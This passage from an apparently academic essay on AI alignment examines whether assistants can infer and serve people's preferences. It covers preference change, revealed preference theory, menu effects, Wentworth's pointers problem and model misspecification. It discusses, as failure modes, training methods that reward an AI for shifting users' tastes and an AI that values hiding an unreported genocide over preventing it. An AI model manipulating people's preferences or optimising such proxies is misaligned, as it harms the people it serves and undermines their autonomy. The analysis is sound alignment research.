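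Designers implicitly choose among these objectives when they pick a training method. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over long periods roughly maximise current utility, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training a reward model once and then optimising it is closer to maximising initial utility. Training chatbots on people's judgements of finished replies is closer to maximising final utility, because a reader whose mind is changed by a reply scores it after the change. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, but they show how a method can unintentionally reward questionable influence. Adding θ to the state and using a single reward function doesn't solve the problem, because the designer must still decide which θ to use when scoring each turn.

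### Setting limits on change

If influence is unavoidable, designers could try to control it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating a person's preferences and beliefs as two separate hidden states that the system must track and whose changes it must keep within limits. Their system improves the person's estimated wellbeing subject to five requirements:

- it should not increase conflict between someone's immediate wants and their deeper commitments;
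- the person should endorse the outcome in retrospect;
- its influence on preferences should stay within a budget;
- factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences should not grow;
- when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The budget compares the person's average θ under the system with their average θ under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It limits both the distance between these averages at each step and the sum of these distances over all steps. Suppose an assistant raises someone's taste for long replies by 0.25 a week for four weeks, while the baseline stays at 0. The sum is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. A sudden jump to 1 in the last week would have the same largest distance but a sum of 1. The budget would therefore penalise the gradual shift more, although Kanwal and Tran worry about rapid ones. Comparing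 averages also misses influence that is equally likely to push someone in either direction.

Requiring retrospective endorsement has the same weakness as serving final utility, because converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The requirement about factual errors could rule out some conversions, but the system would have to tell beliefs from preferences, which it can't do from choices alone.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, distance measure or budget size. They concede that once a model includes changing preferences, it can't determine what the system should do without a judgement about which changes are improvements. They see it as an advantage that their framework makes designers state these judgements openly instead of building them in unnoticed.

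An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why better identification can't replace the judgement. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. Her case has exactly the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the model can recommend both.

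The same question arises for the users who now pick long replies 73% of the time. A good enough experiment could show that the assistant gave them a lasting taste for length, but not whether they had learned to appreciate detail or picked up a habit they would have been better off without. Asking them helps only up to a point, because they would now judge the change with their changed tastes, and before it they didn't know what it was like to enjoy a long reply.

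## Do people have a utility function that could play this role?

Asking which θ an assistant should serve assumes that people have a utility function that causes their choices. For narrow, familiar choices, such as which train to book, they probably have something close enough. They are much less likely to have a single function that covers everything they care about, including outcomes they have never considered.

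### A summary of choices or their cause

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on observed choices, without utility. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that most economists then thought nobody could measure utility, and that Samuelson wanted firmer foundations. His approach, *revealed preference theory*, requires only that purchases be consistent. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they should not buy the second on a day when they could have afforded the first. Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger condition of this kind has the same implications for demand as assuming a utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

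Many economists now hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Samuelson may not have agreed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a theory based on ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring the gaps between them.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the claim that preferences don't exist over and above choices. The two often go together, but inverse reinforcement learning usually accepts the first and has to reject the second, because it treats choices as effects of θ.

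If θ only summarises choices, the graph's arrow from θ to choices points the wrong way. For the person who picks the long reply 73% of the time, the utility difference of 1 is then ln(0.73/0.27), a number calculated from the picks. Changing the picks would change the number, but the number could not cause the picks, because it is not something separate from them.

Beck imagines an intervention to test whether earlier choices cause later ones, as a defender of the summary view might say. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and would also pick a coin toss for a coffee over a coin toss for a tea. If we push their hand so that they take the tea, whatever made them want coffee is still there, so they will still choose the coin toss for coffee. The two choices share a cause, and neither causes the other. The same reasoning applied to the new user whose forced first pick left the second unchanged.

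The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes the kind of cause that the graph needs. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options in light of everything they consider relevant, and says that it combines with their beliefs to cause choices. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who ignored her mistaken belief would conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful. Hausman's ranking also reflects politeness and duty, so an assistant that served it perfectly might still not do what is best for the person.

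Dietrich and List argue that preferences and beliefs are real because the best theories of choice contain functions that play their role. Scientists normally accept that whatever their best theories require exists, as they do with electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. This is a good argument that something in people plays the role of a preference. It gives less support to a θ that assigns a number to every outcome, because Dietrich and List accept that the theories are simplified, and people's systematic biases are a reason to doubt the simplest ones.

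Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, objects that if a preference is whatever plays this part, claims about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which choices. Beck discusses someone who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but would switch to tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. If we have watched them only on ordinary mornings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we have seen, but it is false as a claim about what produces their choices.

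Defenders of revealed preference can respond by counting the choices a person would make as well as those they have made. Their view then covers the switch to tea. It also supports the arrow from the menu to the choice, because it implies what people would pick if an operator drew the menus at random, but it still has no arrow from θ.

The summary view is enough for many forecasts, and we can still use it to test a model. Suppose someone picks the long reply twice as often as the short one when the assistant offers only those two. Under the softmax rule with fixed utilities, the ratio should still be two to one after the assistant adds a third reply. If it isn't, the model is wrong, whether utility causes choices or only summarizes them. These methods also apply to a committee or a firm, which may not have a mind that ranks anything.

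In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference. That may be true for forecasting demand, but a designer who wants a system to act on someone's preferences has to decide what counts as a preference.

### Nobody can set utility directly

Experimenters can assign menus at random but not people's values, so they can't test the arrow from θ as directly as the arrow from the menu.

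The arrow still has a meaning because, on the account of causation Beck uses, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, even if no human could carry out that intervention. But the evidence has to be indirect, and attempts to change what people want usually change other things too, just as making the AI friendlier also changed people's beliefs.

Experiments that give people a goal come closest to setting θ. In the Minecraft study, a different plan would presumably have led players to build a different house. This is good evidence that a goal someone has adopted causes their actions. But the players adopted the plan because they had agreed to take part, and the experiment doesn't show that the values that led them to agree form a utility function.

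Dietrich and List reply that indirect evidence is normal in science. Physicists, for example, infer an electron's presence from its trail in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List add that the evidence can go beyond choices to include other sources, such as what people say about their reasons and measurements of their bodies and brains. Such evidence would help, but each new kind needs its own assumption about how it relates to θ, just as choices need a choice rule.

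### When the menu helps to make the preference

Dietrich and List discuss a dinner guest invented by the economist Amartya Sen. The guest politely takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No fixed ranking of the apples produces both choices.

We can rescue the ranking by describing the options more finely, so that "the medium apple when a larger one is available" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" become different outcomes. But this makes the utility function harder to learn. We can no longer use the guest's choice from three apples to predict their choice from two, unless we also assume something about how politeness works. If every menu creates its own outcomes, we can never vary the menus enough to identify each outcome's utility. Dietrich and List stress that there can still be a fact about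 the guest's real reason, because different explanations predict different answers to questions and different choices elsewhere.

A more radical objection is that people often have no ranking until they have to choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take up this idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, citing the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. They propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates each option by several standards, combines the results if they can, and then decides. How the person combines the results can depend on the context.

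Suppose a person rates a long reply 3 for detail and 1 for ease of reading, and a short reply 1 for detail and 2 for ease. Normally they give detail and ease a weight of 0.5 each, so the long reply is worth 2 and the short one 1.5. If the app displays a reading time beside each reply, they think more about ease, and the weights become 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for ease. The long reply is then worth 1.4 and the short one 1.8. At β = 1, they pick the long reply 62% of the time without the reading times and 40% of the time with them. An observer who pooled equal numbers of choices made with and without reading times would find an almost even split and conclude that the person hardly cares which reply they get.

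In this example the graph needs an arrow from the menu to utility, so utility is no longer exogenous in the graph sense. The effect needn't outlast the choice, unlike a taste that people acquire over months. A designer could redefine θ as the person's ratings on each standard, which the menu doesn't affect, and make the weighing of those standards part of the choice rule. θ is then exogenous again, but the choice rule is more complicated, and behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from the way they plan. The assistant also can't work out from the new θ alone which reply to write. Randomizing whether people see the reading times would show how they choose with and without them, but not which weights the assistant should use.

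Sometimes people can't combine their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equal in value, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. They also think that for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one standard off against another, so a single reward function can work well.

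### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

Even someone with a complete and stable utility function might value things that an AI system can't identify. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, shows this with an idealised person without the usual biases. The person's model of the world is a causal graph over variables X, which include trees, cars and other people's happiness. They observe almost none of these directly and infer them from what they see and hear. They have a utility function u(X) and choose the action with the highest expected utility under this model.

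The person cares about the true values of X, not their own estimates. For example, they want other people to be happy rather than just look happy. They can also care about variables they haven't worked out, such as the happiness of someone they have never heard of. Some of their variables may correspond to nothing real. If they care about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an assistant should do for them.

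In one failure that Wentworth derives, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. Suppose a genocide lowers the person's utility by 100. If the pictures of a world include a news report of mass graves, the person values that world at −100. If not, the person thinks there is a 1% chance of a genocide they can't see, so they value the world at −1, whether or not one is happening. An AI that treats these values as the person's utilities concludes that keeping a genocide out of the news is worth 99 and that preventing an unreported one is worth nothing.

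A similar mistake was possible with the rater who saw only an empty log, and modelling the rater's beliefs was a partial remedy. Wentworth argues that this remedy already requires a match between the person's model of the world and the AI's. To model someone's beliefs about genocide or happiness, the AI has to know which variables in its own model, if any, those beliefs are about.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, because they can't predict what most of those actions would do. We also can't learn from a person's choices how much they value a distant stranger's happiness if nothing they do ever affects it, however varied their menus are.

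Wentworth concludes that the AI faces a dilemma. It may predict badly if it adopts the person's model of the world, errors included, but the things the person values may not appear in a better model. He accepts that many concepts carry over, such as trees, which form a pattern any good observer would notice. An assistant can easily tell what people mean by a "long" reply, but it has more trouble with "helpful" or "fair", which matter more.

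### A good fit with the wrong utility

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why a model can predict choices accurately even when its estimate of θ is not even roughly right. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Training still finds the setting that predicts best, but the hidden variable in that model needn't match anything in the person, even if we call it "utility".

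His example is a model of which drinks people buy that has no record of the temperature. Suppose that a cold drink is worth 2 more than a hot one on warm days and 2 less on cold days, that half of all days are warm, and that β = 1. People then buy the cold drink 88% of the time on warm days and 12% of the time on cold days. The shop also records sunscreen purchases, and 60% of customers buy sunscreen on warm days and 5% on cold days. Among those who buy sunscreen, 82% choose the cold drink, compared with 34% of everyone else. The model therefore estimates that a cold drink is worth 1.5 more than a hot one to people who buy sunscreen and 0.6 less to others.

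These utilities are wrong for every customer, but the model forecasts sales well as long as sunscreen follows the weather. It would fail if the shop acted on it by giving every customer free sunscreen on a cold day. The model would predict that 82% would choose the cold drink, but only 12% would. Steinhardt gives timber auctions as an example with more at stake, because officials who want to change the rules need to know what bidders value to predict their bids under the new ones.

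He suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that an intervention would create. To pass, the model must get right every part of the utility function that would change an action in one of those situations. The test is demanding because we rarely observe the situations that didn't happen, and he doesn't know how to train models to pass it. It also can't check values that never affect an action, such as those about distant strangers.

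Wentworth thinks the problem is worse than Steinhardt suggests. Designers can improve the AI's model, but they can't choose the person's own model of the world, which is also misspecified.

### A different target and a different kind of evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to meet standards for their role, negotiated by the people affected, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. A good assistant, for example, wouldn't assume that what someone wants in one context carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best, and it might refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already works this way to some extent, because the people who compare replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would want for themselves.

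This proposal changes the purpose of preference inference but still requires it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, an assistant that follows every standard of its role still has to find out which train the user wants. The standards limit the damage when it guesses wrong, but they don't settle the hardest cases. A good assistant should let people's values grow without manipulating them, and someone still has to decide which changes count as growth.

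de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, keeps the person's values as the target but adds a source of evidence. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour says nothing about whether he would mind one. Anyone could still guess that he would, because a scorpion threatens his health, which he plainly values. People value many things as a means to others, so an observer who knows some of their values can work out more.

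He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value of o in itself. In the simplest case, Impact(o, x) is how much the person expects o to change the probability of x, multiplied by how much better x is than its absence. Suppose Miriam values avoiding the flu at 10 and thinks a vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 70% to 90%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its total value to her is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An ordinary utility function would contain the 2 but not the reason for it. An observer who knows the reason can predict that she would also value other ways of avoiding the flu, and that she wouldn't bother with the vaccine if she thought she was already immune.

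But seeing Miriam get vaccinated doesn't reveal why she did it. Someone who values being vaccinated at 2 in itself and doesn't care about the flu would make the same choice, just as the same clicks fitted both a taste for reading long replies and a taste for clicking "long". To tell these reasons apart, the observer needs to see other choices or already know something about what people value. De Font-Reaulx's criticism of inverse reinforcement learning is also too broad, because models of sequential choice already separate the reward of a state from the value of what it leads to.

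Neither proposal does without all five assumptions:

| Assumption | Standards for the assistant's role | Values inferred from other values |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction doesn't change utility | Removed for the standards, if people settle them outside the conversation; kept for what the user wants | Removed for means, whose value can change with beliefs; kept for basic values |
| Utility is stable over time | Removed for the standards, which people can renegotiate; kept for what the user wants while the assistant learns it | Removed for means; kept for basic values |
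| No hidden common cause | Kept | Kept wherever the evidence is behaviour |
| The choice rule is known | Kept, and raters' judgements need one too | Kept, and the observer must also know what the person thinks leads to what |
| Menus vary enough | Kept | Removed for outcomes that matter only as a means; kept for basic values |

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, their values and beliefs together explain why they buy cigarettes. An assistant could infer both correctly and still not know whether to help them buy more.
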